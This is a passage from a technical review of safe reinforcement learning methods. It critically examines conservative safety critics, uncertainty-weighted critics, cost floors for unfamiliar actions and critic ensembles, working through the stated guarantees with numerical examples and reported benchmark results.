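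The formula also shows that the margin depends on how the policy differs from the buffer, not on how often the agent has visited the state. If the two agree, with $\beta = \pi = (0.99, 0.01)$, both shifts are zero, even if the agent has visited the state 100 times and tried the second action only about once. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the shifts would stay at $+0.8\alpha$ and $-0.8\alpha$ after a million visits, whereas DOPE's margin shrinks with the square root of the visit count.

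Mismatch and ignorance partly overlap. When a policy starts choosing an action that rarely appears in the buffer, $\pi/\beta$ becomes large and the estimate rises steeply, as it should for a novel action. But the penalty uses only states from the buffer, so it adds no direct margin for states the agent has never visited.

### How the agent uses the estimates

Before each step, the agent filters its actions:

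1. It draws an action from its policy and checks whether the estimated failure probability is at most a limit $\epsilon$.
2. It repeats this for up to 100 draws.
3. It executes the draw with the lowest estimate. If no draw meets the limit, it executes the lowest one anyway.

The limit is $\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat{V}_C)$, where $\hat{V}_C$ is the average failure rate observed in the previous round of episodes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerated failure rate $\chi$ of 0.03 and an observed rate of 0.01, the limit is 0.0002. If the agent failed more often than the designer allows, $\epsilon$ is negative, and no estimate above zero can pass. The filter then only ranks the actions, and the agent takes the one that looks least risky, even if its risk is high.

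The lowered estimates matter because the penalty raises the average estimate over actions drawn from $\pi$, whereas the filter picks the action with the lowest estimate among them. In the example with $\alpha = 0.1$, the policy chooses the second action only 10% of the time, but the chance of drawing it at least once in 100 draws is over 99.99%. The filter would then pick it because of its estimate of 0.07, and the agent would run a risk of 0.15 instead of 0.10. If the agent tries this action often, new data and a rising $\beta$ may change the estimate, but an action whose risk is overestimated may never get the data needed to correct it.

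Training the policy uses the critic differently. The update maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_R\big] - \lambda\Big(\hat{V}_C + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_C\big] - \chi\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. The reward advantage $A_R$ is how much more reward an action leads to than the old policy's average action in the same state, and $\hat{A}_C$ is the critic's estimate of the same difference for cost. The overall level of risk comes from the observed failure rate $\hat{V}_C$, and the critic supplies only the predicted change. Adding the same amount to all the estimates in a state leaves the advantages unchanged, so a uniformly pessimistic critic would not make this update any more cautious.

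A second constraint keeps each new policy close to the old one. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed, may be at most $\delta$. If an update exceeds this limit, the program shortens the step as many as 20 times and, if that fails, keeps the old policy.

### What the theorem guarantees in numbers

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\omega$, the true failure probability of each updated policy satisfies

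$$V_C^{\text{new}} \ \le\ \chi + \zeta + D - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{with}\quad D = \epsilon_C\,\sqrt{2\delta}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The sampling error $\zeta$ is the error in the observed failure rate, and it shrinks with more samples. $\Delta$ is how much the critic overestimates the new policy's average cost advantage. The term $D$ accounts for the new policy visiting different states from the old one. It contains $\epsilon_C$, the size of the largest average cost advantage in any state.

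The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$. If $\epsilon_C$ is 0.1, then $D$ is

$$\frac{0.141 \times 0.99 \times 0.1}{0.0001} \approx 140.$$

Without sampling error, and with $\chi = 0.03$, the theorem limits the failure probability to $140.03 - 100\Delta$. Every probability is at most 1, so the limit is informative only if $\Delta$ exceeds about 1.39. Even with a shorter horizon ($\gamma = 0.9$), $D$ is still about 1.3. To reduce $D$ to 0.01 with $\gamma = 0.99$, the designer would have to set $\delta$ to about $5 \times 10^{-11}$, roughly 200 million times smaller than in the experiments.

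The proof in the appendix has to be more cautious still, because nobody can compute $\epsilon_C$ before the update. It uses the worst case $\epsilon_C \le 2$, and concludes that the new policy respects the limit $\chi$ if

$$\Delta > \frac{2\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} + (1-\gamma)\zeta.$$

With the published settings, the right-hand side is at least 28. The critic's output is capped at 1. If it also stays above 0, cost advantages lie between $-1$ and 1, so no overestimate of an advantage can exceed 2 and the condition cannot be met. This range would justify replacing the worst case of 2 with 1, but the requirement would still be 14.

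The appendix also derives a minimum value for $\alpha$ from this condition. The minimum is inversely proportional to the mismatch between successive policies, which the constraint on policy changes keeps small. For small changes, the $\chi^2$ divergence is about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so $\delta = 0.01$ allows an average mismatch of about 0.02. Ignoring sampling errors, $\alpha$ would have to exceed $28/0.02 = 1{,}400$. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used 0.5. They also explain that a very large value would not work because the critic would reject every action. An agent that kept resampling until one passed would never move, so they stop after 100 draws.

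The proof also has a gap in how it uses the filter. It starts from the premise that every executed action has an estimate of at most $\epsilon$, then applies the same limit to the average over the new policy's actions, which have not been filtered. Even for executed actions, the premise fails whenever the agent runs out of draws. Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede that this breaks the guarantee early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate, but say the guarantee holds for most of training. Their evidence is the observed failure rate, which can be low even if the theorem's premises are false.

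Another of their theorems bounds the total number of failures during training by a multiple of $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|T}$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $T$ is the number of steps. Like DOPE, the proof uses visit counts for each state-action pair. A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, which makes the bound infinite.

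### Failures during simulated training

The experiments are a better argument for the method than the theorem. Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained agents on five simulated tasks:

- steering a point-shaped agent past traps,
- steering a car past traps,
- pushing an upright block with a robot arm without toppling it,
- pushing a block without leaving a marked area,
- walking with a four-legged robot without falling.

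In the trap tasks, the agent fails after spending 25 steps inside traps. The walking robot started from a controller that could already stand. Each episode lasted up to 500 steps, and the results are averages over four random seeds.

The comparison included an agent without safety constraints, the same agent with a penalty of 10 for each failure, and constrained policy optimization, which enforces a cost limit at each policy update. The closest competitor was Q-ensembles, a safety critic that uses disagreement among 20 networks to make its estimates more cautious. The conservative critic cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. Constrained policy optimization and Q-ensembles also eventually reached almost zero failures, but the conservative critic did so much earlier, which matters in safe exploration because every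 failure during training counts.

Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning, so the designer's setting had the intended effect, but failures could still exceed the limit. Even with $\chi = 0$, Bharadhwaj and colleagues saw "quite a few failures", which they attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. In the car task, filling the buffer beforehand with 1,000 transitions labeled safe or unsafe by hand reduced failures considerably.

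It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from overestimation. No comparison removes only the penalty and keeps the filter and the policy update. The closest test compared three penalty weights, $\alpha = 0.05$, 0.5 and 5, which gave almost the same performance. In the table formula, the shift at the largest weight is 100 times the shift at the smallest. If the agent's safety depended on the size of the margin, such a change should matter. The filter may mostly need a usable ranking of actions, which an ordinary safety critic can also provide. Srinivasan and colleagues' plain critic had already cut a robot's falls to about a third.

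Bharadhwaj and colleagues report failures and rewards but do not compare the critic's estimates with measured failure probabilities. Their experiments therefore support the claim that the whole system fails less often, but they do not show how often the estimate is an upper bound on the true probability.

### The cost of inflated estimates

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that the conservative critic inflates costs over large regions, including safe ones, which blurs the boundary between a hazard and its surroundings. An agent that learns by following its critic's gradient then gets little guidance on which way to move.

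Bethell and colleagues tested this in CarGoal2, a simulated task in which a car must reach a goal among 20 randomly placed hazards. They mapped each critic's predicted costs and compared the map's slopes with those of the true costs. The mean squared error was 0.58 for a plain safety critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for their own method, the Uncertain Safety Critic. The conservative critic's error had a wide spread (1.37), but the ranking is consistent with their argument. The conservative critic did best on a different measure, how well a critic separates hazardous from safe regions, with an error of 0.04 against 0.08 for the Uncertain Safety Critic and 0.09 for the plain one. Bethell and colleagues attribute that result to the conservative critic inflating its cost estimates uniformly.

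Slope error measures how useful a critic is for learning, not whether its estimates are high enough. A critic that adds 10 to every true cost and one that subtracts 10 both have perfect slopes, but only the first gives an upper bound.

The Uncertain Safety Critic keeps a conservative penalty but gives it a different weight for each transition. The weight depends on an uncertainty score,

$$u(s,a) = g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \kappa I\Big)^{-1} g,$$

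where $g$ lists how much the critic's output at $(s,a)$ would change with each network weight, the $g_i$ are the same lists for a batch of training examples, and $\kappa$ is a small constant. The score is low if similar examples in the batch already pin down the relevant weights. For a linear model with fixed features, this formula gives the usual statistical uncertainty, up to a noise factor, and it is a close relative of the Gaussian process variance in SafeOpt. In the neural network, however, the features change throughout training, and the sum covers a batch of only 64 transitions instead of all the data.

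The program takes the logarithm of $1+u$ and doubles it if the predicted cost is above the batch average. Pessimism should therefore concentrate on actions that are both uncertain and costly. However, the loss as printed would lower the estimated costs of alternative actions, the opposite of what the text describes, so the formula presumably contains a sign error. Bethell and colleagues also prove that the penalty is larger if the alternative actions are random than if they come from the policy. Their inequality subtracts the logarithm of the number of sampled actions, which is about 4.2 for 64 actions, so the result is informative only if the costs of risky actions exceed that of the safest by more than 4.2 standard deviations. The theorem compares two training penalties and does not bound the true cost.

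In a second step, the program trains the critic on invented cost targets for the most uncertain transitions. Each target is a weighted average of the costs of nearby examples, and a limit on the size of the update reduces the effect of bad targets. The averages are reasonable estimates if costs change gradually, but the program never checks whether they do. LoSBO also uses neighboring points, but it adds a margin for the fastest possible change between them. Interpolation adds no such margin, so a narrow hazard between two safe examples would receive a low cost. It can also lower a region's uncertainty score without any new observations there.

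### Ten deployment runs

After training, Bethell and colleagues ran each agent ten times per task. The table gives the mean cost and its spread. For tasks where at least one of the three critics had a success rate below 100%, it also gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

| Task (budget) | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 4.8 ± 5.9 | 2.0 ± 6.0 | 0.7 ± 2.1 |
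| CarGoal2 (5) | 31.2 ± 33.3 | 27.0 ± 17.5 | 20.3 ± 24.6 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 0.0 ± 0.0, 50% | 7.9 ± 15.9, 70% | 15.9 ± 28.4, 100% |
| CarButton2 (5) | 0.0 ± 0.0, 0% | 14.1 ± 17.4, 80% | 13.6 ± 13.7, 100% |
| FetchReach (5) | 3.1 ± 1.1 | 3.0 ± 1.2 | 2.5 ± 1.3 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 0.5 ± 0.9 | 16.0 ± 10.1 | 0.2 ± 0.4 |

In CarGoal2, the Uncertain Safety Critic had the lowest cost of the three, but its mean of 20.3 is four times the budget of 5. The units are uncertain, because each contact with a hazard adds 0.2 to the cost in the task description, while the deployment costs look like whole counts. If they are counts of contacts, then at 0.2 each the three costs are 6.2, 5.4 and 4.1, and only the Uncertain Safety Critic is within the budget.

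On either reading, ten runs are too few to rank the methods in this task. The figures after the ± signs appear to be standard deviations over the ten runs. If so, the difference of 6.7 between the conservative critic and the Uncertain Safety Critic has a standard error of about 9.6, and chance could easily produce it. Constrained policy optimization, which does not use a safety critic, had a cost of 21.5 in the same task. In CarGoal1, the means and spreads imply that each of the two pessimistic critics had nine runs with zero cost and one with a cost of 20 for the conservative critic and 7 for the Uncertain Safety Critic, so the apparent threefold improvement comes from a single run of each.

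The larger differences in the table are more informative. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated runner must stay below a speed limit, the conservative critic had a cost of 16.0, compared with 0.5 for the plain critic, so training a critic to overestimate cost evidently does not ensure a safer agent. In the two button tasks, the plain critic had zero cost, but its safety came with poor task performance: it reached the goal in half of the runs in one task and in none in the other. The Uncertain Safety Critic always reached the goal, but its mean cost in CarButton1 was twice that of the conservative critic.

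These results concern a reimplementation of the conservative critic that trains the agent with a different algorithm, DDPG, and a discount factor of 0.95. DDPG improves its policy by following the critic's slope with respect to the action, so flat estimates directly impair learning. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' original update instead compares the values of sampled actions. Learning would also be impaired there if all the estimates reached the cap, but the update does not depend on slopes in the same way.

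In their conference abstract, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) report about 40% fewer safety violations and about 83% less slope error. The 83% corresponds to the drop in slope error from 0.58 to 0.10, so it is relative to the plain critic. The 40% is close to the reduction in training cost in CarButton1, from 9.5 for an agent with no safety mechanism to 6.0 for the Uncertain Safety Critic. The conservative critic's training cost in that task was slightly lower, at 5.6.

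### Ranking errors without covering them

Bethell and colleagues also plotted the critic's prediction error against their uncertainty score, and the error rose almost steadily with the score. They conclude from this reliability curve that the estimates are "well-calibrated", but the curve cannot establish calibration in the sense that matters for a safety bound.

Suppose three groups of actions have uncertainty scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the critic underestimates their costs by 10, 20 and 30. Error rises perfectly with uncertainty, yet adding the score to the estimate as a margin still leaves it too low for every action, so coverage is 0%. Multiplying the score by 10 would fix the bound in this example, but the curve does not show that factor. Finding it requires setting a confidence level and counting how often the true cost lies below the resulting bound.

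An average can also hide large errors. If the errors in a group average 10 but range from 0 to 40, a margin of 10 is too small for many of them. A plot of error size also does not show whether the cost was overestimated or underestimated, and only underestimates are dangerous here.

A second plot shows that the error falls if one keeps only the predictions with the lowest uncertainty. Bethell and colleagues call it a risk–coverage curve, but "coverage" here means the share of predictions kept, not the share of true values that lie within a bound. Both plots are good evidence that the score ranks predictions by reliability. This is an advantage over the conservative critic, whose margin depends on policy mismatch. It justifies using the score to decide where to be more careful, though the designer still has to choose how much more careful to be.

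### A cost floor for unfamiliar actions

In offline learning, the agent has to learn from a fixed data set and cannot try an unfamiliar action to find out what it costs. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, respond by setting a minimum estimated cost for such actions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The program labels each recorded action by the worst discounted cost that follows within a set number of steps, so that an action shortly before a collision counts as unsafe.
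2. A generative network learns to produce new state-action pairs that resemble the data. A classifier trained on the labels picks out the unsafe ones.
3. The program also asks the network for pairs with cost labels outside the recorded range. It keeps those that the network reconstructs poorly and treats them as unfamiliar.
4. The critic learns from the data as usual, but its average estimate over the unsafe and unfamiliar pairs must be at least a floor $\epsilon_{\text{cost}}$.

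The policy's cost limit is also $\epsilon_{\text{cost}}$, so an action whose estimated cost is at the floor uses up the entire allowance. That discourages the policy from choosing the action, whatever its true cost. This form of pessimism is more direct than an estimated margin because the critic does not have to be accurate for these actions. However, the program must identify which actions are unfamiliar.

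Tao and colleagues enforce the floor with a multiplier $\lambda_c$, and their derivation leads to

$$Q = \mathcal{B}Q + \frac{\lambda_c}{2}\cdot\frac{\nu(s,a)}{d(s,a)},$$

where $\nu$ is the frequency of a pair among the generated examples and $d$ its frequency in the data. This resembles the formula for the conservative critic without the $-1$, so the added amount is never negative. No action ends up below its target, which removes one of the weaknesses of the earlier loss. However, the derivation requires $d$ to be positive everywhere. A pair that never occurs in the data has $d = 0$, so the formula does not apply to the actions that are most unfamiliar.

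The floor also applies only to an average. With a floor of 10, estimates of 19 for one generated action and 1 for another meet the requirement because they average 10. Tao and colleagues prove that every estimate reaches the floor if $\lambda_c$ is large enough, but the required size depends on the true cost values, which the critic is supposed to estimate. During training, the program instead adjusts $\lambda_c$ to meet the average requirement.

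Tao and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks, with 20 episodes and three seeds per result. On a scale where 1 is the cost limit, its average cost was 0.08 and its highest cost on any task was 0.21. The lowest average cost among ten competing methods was 0.25. That competitor earned an average reward of 0.48, compared with 0.72 for Tao and colleagues' method. These are strong results on the benchmark, but the floor may not be the only cause, because the method also lowers the estimated reward of the same unsafe and unfamiliar actions.

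The results depend heavily on the rule that labels actions as unsafe. In a task with a speed limit for a four-legged robot, a one-step lookahead led to a cost of 2.66, well over the limit. A 14-step lookahead reduced the cost to 0.07 with a reward of 0.83, and at 32 steps both the cost and the reward were zero.

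## Ensemble disagreement as a confidence bound

Tao and colleagues need a separate generative network to find unfamiliar actions, but an ensemble of critics provides a simpler signal. Networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data tend to make similar predictions where data is plentiful and different ones where it is scarce. Their disagreement can therefore replace $\sigma$ in a bound of the form $\mu + k\sigma$, which has the same form as SafeOpt's. Ensembles of dynamics models, which predict the next state instead of the cost, use the same idea.

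### From several critics to one estimate

With $N$ critics $\hat{Q}_1, \dots, \hat{Q}_N$, the two common pessimistic estimates are

$$\bar{Q}_C = \operatorname{mean}_i \hat{Q}_i + k \cdot \operatorname{SD}_i \hat{Q}_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar{Q}_C = \max_i \hat{Q}_i.$$

Suppose five critics predict costs of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 for the action in the running example. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so $k = 2$ gives an estimate of 22.8. Taking the maximum prediction instead gives 22. Both estimates are below the budget of 25, so the agent would take an action whose true cost is 30. A multiplier above about 3.5 would have prevented this, but only a multiplier of about 7 would have made the estimate an upper bound on the true cost.

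Using the maximum prediction avoids choosing $k$, but the number of critics similarly affects how pessimistic the estimate is. If the predictions were draws from a normal distribution, the highest of four would be on average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 64 about 2.3. Reaching 30 standard deviations would require more than a trillion critics.

### Errors that all the critics share

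One can split the error of each critic into two parts:

$$\hat{Q}_i = Q_C^\pi + b + e_i.$$

All critics share the error $b$, while $e_i$ differs between critics and averages zero. The standard deviation measures only the typical size of $e_i$, because adding $b$ to every prediction does not change how far apart the predictions are. In the example, $b$ is $-10$ and the $e_i$ range from $-2$ to 2. Training more critics gives a more precise estimate of $Q_C^\pi + b$, but no information about $b$.

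Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) state in *Why So Pessimistic?* that the spread among critics comes only from their random initial weights, since the data, policy, network architecture and training procedure are all fixed. They treat the resulting distribution over critics as a belief about the values, but it does not quantify uncertainty about the environment. In practice, the random order of training batches adds some variation, which is also unrelated to the true cost.

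Shared errors have several causes:

- *The same data.* If an action leads to a crash half the time, but the buffer contains only one attempt, which happened to go well, every critic learns that the action is harmless.
- *The same architecture.* Similar networks fill gaps in the data in similar ways. A narrow hazard between two safe examples can be missing from all of their predictions.
- *Bootstrapped targets.* All the critics evaluate the same policy's next actions. If they all underestimate the cost of an untried action, the error enters all of their targets.

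Policy training then favors the actions that all the critics underestimate, just as it favors those that a single critic underestimates.

For very wide networks, the spread has an exact formula. Ghasemipour and colleagues use a known result about networks of infinite width. If such a network starts with predictions $Q_i^{(0)}$ and trains on inputs $X$ with targets $Y$, its final prediction at a new input $x$ is

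$$\hat{Q}_i(x) = Q_i^{(0)}(x) + w(x)^\top\big(Y - Q_i^{(0)}(X)\big),$$

where the weights $w(x)$ describe how strongly the architecture links $x$ to each training input. If all networks have the same targets, $Y$ contributes the same amount to every prediction and drops out of the spread. What remains is the variation in $Q_i^{(0)}(x) - w(x)^\top Q_i^{(0)}(X)$, which depends only on the initial weights and on where the data lies.

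SafeOpt's $\sigma_t$ does not depend on the measured values either, but the ensemble has no equivalent of the multiplier $\beta_t$ that makes SafeOpt's bound valid. It also doesn't account for noise, because these networks fit every target exactly. After a single observation of an immediate cost, all the networks predict the same value at that input, so the margin is zero. In the earlier example with three states, DOPE's margin after one visit is 6.2 for a cost that cannot exceed 1, which correctly reflects how little information one observation provides.

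A small experiment in the same paper shows how much the spread depends on the network. The agent moves along a line from left to right, and the data has a gap in the middle, so the value estimates should be uncertain for every starting point from which the agent still has to cross it. An ensemble of 64 ordinary small networks produced this pattern. But with the parameterization that the theory assumes, the spread became very small as the networks grew from 32 to 32,768 units, even on the same data. A different way of scaling the weights preserved the pattern even in the widest networks. A designer who uses the spread as a margin therefore changes that margin by changing the network's width or parameterization.

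### Random priors for regions without data

Ensemble members can also agree where they have no data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) note in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that if an agent has never seen a reward, all members of its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere. The same problem can arise with costs when a cautious agent has not yet had an accident. Every recorded cost is zero, so the critics may predict zero for untried actions too, with no spread to indicate uncertainty.

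Osband and colleagues give each member $i$ a second network $p_i$ with fixed random weights. The member's prediction is $f_i + p_i$, and training adjusts only $f_i$ so that the sum fits the data. The sums agree at recorded inputs but differ elsewhere, because training doesn't force $f_i$ to cancel $p_i$ there. Each member also trains on its own random half of the transitions, so a lucky observation affects only some of them.

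For linear models with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure with added noise produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of plausible models given the data. They have no such proof for deep networks. Even in the linear case, the designer has to choose the scale on which the random functions vary. If they vary by about 1 in a region where the true cost is 30, the margin will be far too small. This scale plays a role similar to the norm limit $B$ in SafeOpt, and the designer has just as little basis for choosing it.

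### Shared pessimistic targets can reverse the margin

When critics bootstrap, the designer can add the pessimism at two points. With independent targets, each critic learns from its own prediction for the next state, and the program computes the pessimistic estimate only when it needs one:

$$y_i = c + \gamma\,\hat{Q}_i(s',a').$$

With shared targets, the program first combines the predictions into a pessimistic estimate and then trains all the critics on it:

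$$y = c + \gamma\big(\operatorname{mean}_i \hat{Q}_i(s',a') + \operatorname{SD}_i \hat{Q}_i(s',a')\big).$$

Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that sharing can make estimates optimistic, even though it adds a margin of caution at every step. They also found it to be the more common choice in the literature. Their analysis concerns rewards, where pessimism means subtracting the spread. It also applies to costs, because treating the reward as minus the cost turns their lower bound on reward into an upper bound on cost.

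They again use infinitely wide networks. Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the weights $w$ for the next state-action pairs in the data. It describes how the prediction for each next pair depends on the targets of all recorded transitions. Let $u_i$ be the part of critic $i$'s predictions that comes from its initial weights. Repeated bootstrapping multiplies errors by

$$G = I + \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \dots + \gamma^t W^t.$$

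After many rounds, both methods arrive at the same estimate without pessimism, plus a margin:

$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(G u_i)^2\big]} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } G\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[u_i^2\big]},$$

with squares and roots taken for each entry separately. Independent targets carry each critic's deviation through the later steps and then measure the spread. The result is a square root, which cannot be negative. Shared targets measure the spread at each step and then carry it through $G$. Since $W$ can contain negative weights, so can $G$, and the supposed margin can end up below zero.

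Negative weights can occur even in simple models. When a linear model without a constant term raises its output at some input $x$, it lowers its output at $-x$ by the same amount. Suppose two next pairs have uncorrelated deviations with standard deviations of 1 and 4, and the second affects the prediction for the first with a discounted weight of $-0.4$. The shared margin for the first pair is $1 - 0.4 \times 4 = -0.6$, so the "upper bound" is lower than the plain estimate. The independent margin is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 1.9$.

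With a weight of $+0.4$, the independent margin would still be 1.9, but the shared one would be 2.6. When all weights are positive, the shared margin is never smaller than the independent one, and over many steps it can be much larger. If each step adds an uncorrelated deviation of size 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the shared margin approaches 100 and the independent margin about 7. Shared targets can therefore make an agent either reckless or far too cautious, depending on how the network generalizes.

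To check that the reversal can occur, Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with linear critics, 60 input dimensions, 25 transitions and $\gamma = 0.5$. They discarded the runs in which bootstrapping could diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, the pessimism term became a bonus for at least one state-action pair. The reversal therefore does not require a carefully contrived problem, but this count is weak evidence of how often it happens in real tasks, which may behave differently.

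There is a second way for shared targets to remove uncertainty. Suppose that a critic represents its estimate as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and learns from an independent target with mean $\mu_Y$ and variance $\sigma_Y^2$. The expected squared error is

$$(\mu - \mu_Y)^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma_Y^2,$$

which is smallest at $\sigma = 0$. However uncertain the target is, training removes the uncertainty from the estimate. Osband and colleagues use this result to explain why each member of an ensemble should learn from its own target. If one state always leads to another without any cost in between, the uncertainty about both should be the same up to discounting, and with separate targets it is.

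Independent targets ensure only that the pessimistic estimate is never below the ensemble's average. In the running example that average is 20, so an estimate of 22.8 satisfies the guarantee even though the true cost is 30.

### Separate networks in the maze benchmarks

Ghasemipour and colleagues built an offline method, MSG, that trains each critic on its own independent targets and improves the policy using the mean of the critics' estimates minus a multiple of their standard deviation. In the hardest tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze after learning from recorded walks along arbitrary paths. On the two data sets for the largest maze, MSG with 64 networks scored 72.6 and 71.4, against 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method. With four networks, it scored 46.8 and 58.2.

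Switching to shared targets changes two lines of code. One shared variant uses the mean minus the standard deviation, and the other uses the minimum. Both failed completely in the medium and large mazes, with 4 networks and with 64. On easier locomotion tasks, sharing the mean minus the standard deviation did worse than using a single network. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the shared minimum performed on these tasks with 4 networks, but with 64 the shared minimum did sharply worse in 7 of 12 settings. The shared variants had only two random seeds per setting, but complete failure across several mazes is hard to attribute to chance.

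On all the maze tasks, the tuned multiplier $k$ was 4 or 8 standard deviations. The search tried only those two values, so it does not show that smaller ones fail. If the spread were a calibrated normal standard deviation, the truth would lie more than 4 standard deviations to one side of the mean only about once in 30,000 cases. But the multiplier was chosen by score, and nobody checked how often the bound held. Outside a simulator, a designer cannot find $k$ by trial and error, and the same is true of SafeOpt's norm limit $B$.

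For seven of the nine maze data sets, the best version with 64 networks also used a conservative penalty like the one in the previous section. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that such a penalty can be necessary when the data covers only a narrow range of behavior, as recordings of an expert do. They believe an ensemble cannot predict the values of poor actions if the data contains none. A cautious agent tends to collect this kind of data.

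Separate networks are expensive. Training with 64 of them ran at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tested three cheaper designs from supervised learning:

- *Multi-head* networks share all layers except the last, which has one output per member.
- *Multi-input multi-output* networks process several copies of the input in one network and split the output into several predictions.
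- *Batch ensembles* share their main weights and rescale them slightly for each member.

A multi-head ensemble with 64 members kept 88% of the single network's speed. All three designs were competitive on the easier locomotion tasks, batch ensembles most of all, but they failed in the mazes under most settings. A plausible reason is that members with shared layers also share even more of their errors.

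### The maximum of four critics

*Why So Pessimistic?* had little effect on at least one recent safety method. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* uses a shield to screen the actions of an agent that adapts to a new task without changing its weights. The shield takes the highest of four critics' cost predictions for each action and makes the action less likely if that prediction exceeds the remaining cost budget. The critics train on a shared pessimistic target, the higher prediction of two randomly drawn critics.

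The program also multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task, before comparing it with the predicted cost. With 20 left, an action with a predicted cost of up to 25 or 30 incurs no penalty. This offsets some of the pessimism that the maximum adds. The designer chose both the maximum and the multiplier, and neither is tied to a confidence level.

The paper does check whether the estimates are consistent from one step to the next. For each transition, it tests whether

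$$\bar{Q}_C(s,a) \ \ge\ c + \gamma \min_{a'} \bar{Q}_C(\hat{s}',a'),$$

where $\hat{s}'$ is the predicted next state and the minimum covers the candidate actions there. The table shows how often this held for the mean of the four critics and for their maximum.

| Task | Mean of four critics | Maximum of four critics |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room (grid world) | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Point robot | 93.2% | 89.8% |
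| Car | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| Ant | 88.6% | 89.9% |

Taking the maximum of the critics' estimates helped in three tasks and made the results slightly worse in two. It can make them worse because it raises the estimates on both sides of the inequality. Violations of the inequality matter because the paper's bound on how far the cost can exceed its limit adds them up over all the steps of an episode, along with two other kinds of error. The bound uses undiscounted costs, so the percentages check it only indirectly. The percentages also don't measure coverage, because the test compares the critics with their own later predictions and never with the true cumulative cost.

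After a short adaptation period, the shielded agent's average cost was equal to or lower than the unshielded agent's in all five tasks. In the Ant task, the shield reduced the average cost from 1.34 to 0.34. The paper presents this as an empirical improvement and states that its analysis does not certify that the running system is safe.

### When an ensemble does give a valid bound

Cassel and Rosenberg (2026), in *Quantile of Means*, prove that an ensemble can replace an explicit margin in problems with finitely many states and actions. Their method estimates the mean of a non-negative loss as follows:

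1. Split the observations into $M$ groups that have no observation in common.
2. In each group, add up the losses and divide by the number of observations plus one.
3. Sort the $M$ results and take the one at position $M/65$, rounded up.

A theorem by Uriel Feige implies that each group's result lies below the true mean with probability at least 1/13, whatever the distribution of the losses. Because the groups are independent, it is very unlikely that fewer than one in 65 results lie below the true mean. With $M \ge 26\ln(1/\delta)$ groups, the estimate is at most the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.01$, this requires 120 groups, and the estimate is the second-lowest result.

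The groups are independent because each observation goes to only one of them. A lucky outcome therefore misleads a single group, rather than every member as in a typical deep ensemble, where all members learn from the same observations. This method needs far more members than deep methods use. For the problem with three states and 10,000 episodes from the discussion of DOPE, the formula for the full algorithm gives 495 groups, whereas the shield uses four critics.

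The bound is also on the wrong side for safety, which needs an estimate above the true cost. Cassel and Rosenberg need one *below* the true loss to encourage exploration. Taking a high result instead of a low one can still underestimate the cost. Suppose an action costs 1,000 with probability 0.1% and nothing otherwise, so its mean cost is 1. With one observation in each of 120 groups, there is an 89% chance that all of them are zero, and then even the highest result is too low. If the cost has a known maximum $R$, the method can be reversed by applying the theorem to $R$ minus the cost. This amounts to adding one imaginary observation of cost $R$ to each group and taking the second-highest result. With 100 observations per group, every result in the example would then be at least 9.9, which is valid but loose for a true mean of 1.

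For problems with several steps, Cassel and Rosenberg estimate the value of the next state with the same rule and give the result to all the groups. The groups therefore share targets, but the margin still cannot reverse. In a table, the estimate for a state is an average over next states, weighted by observed frequencies. Because these weights are never negative, lowering the value of a next state can never raise the current estimate, and the proof uses this at every step. The reversal that Ghasemipour and colleagues found requires both shared targets and a model that can generalize with negative weights, as neural networks can. Whether the proof extends to linear models or neural networks is an open question.

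### Treating the critics' errors as correlated

Taking the maximum across critics separately for each action can exaggerate the risk of a policy that mixes several actions. Suppose one critic predicts costs of 10 and 20 for two actions, and another predicts 20 and 10. For a policy that chooses each action half the time, both critics predict an average cost of 15. But the maximum for each action is 20, so the pessimistic estimate for the policy is also 20.

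*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) replaces this rule with a set of plausible value combinations and assumes the worst one. The usual minimum for rewards corresponds to a box, in which every action can have its worst value at once. An ellipsoid also accounts for which values tend to be high or low together. The paper compares the two on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, using scores that measure reward, with 100 corresponding to a reference policy. With only 1,000 recorded transitions, the ellipsoid scored 97 and the box 69. With 100,000, they scored 104 and 98.

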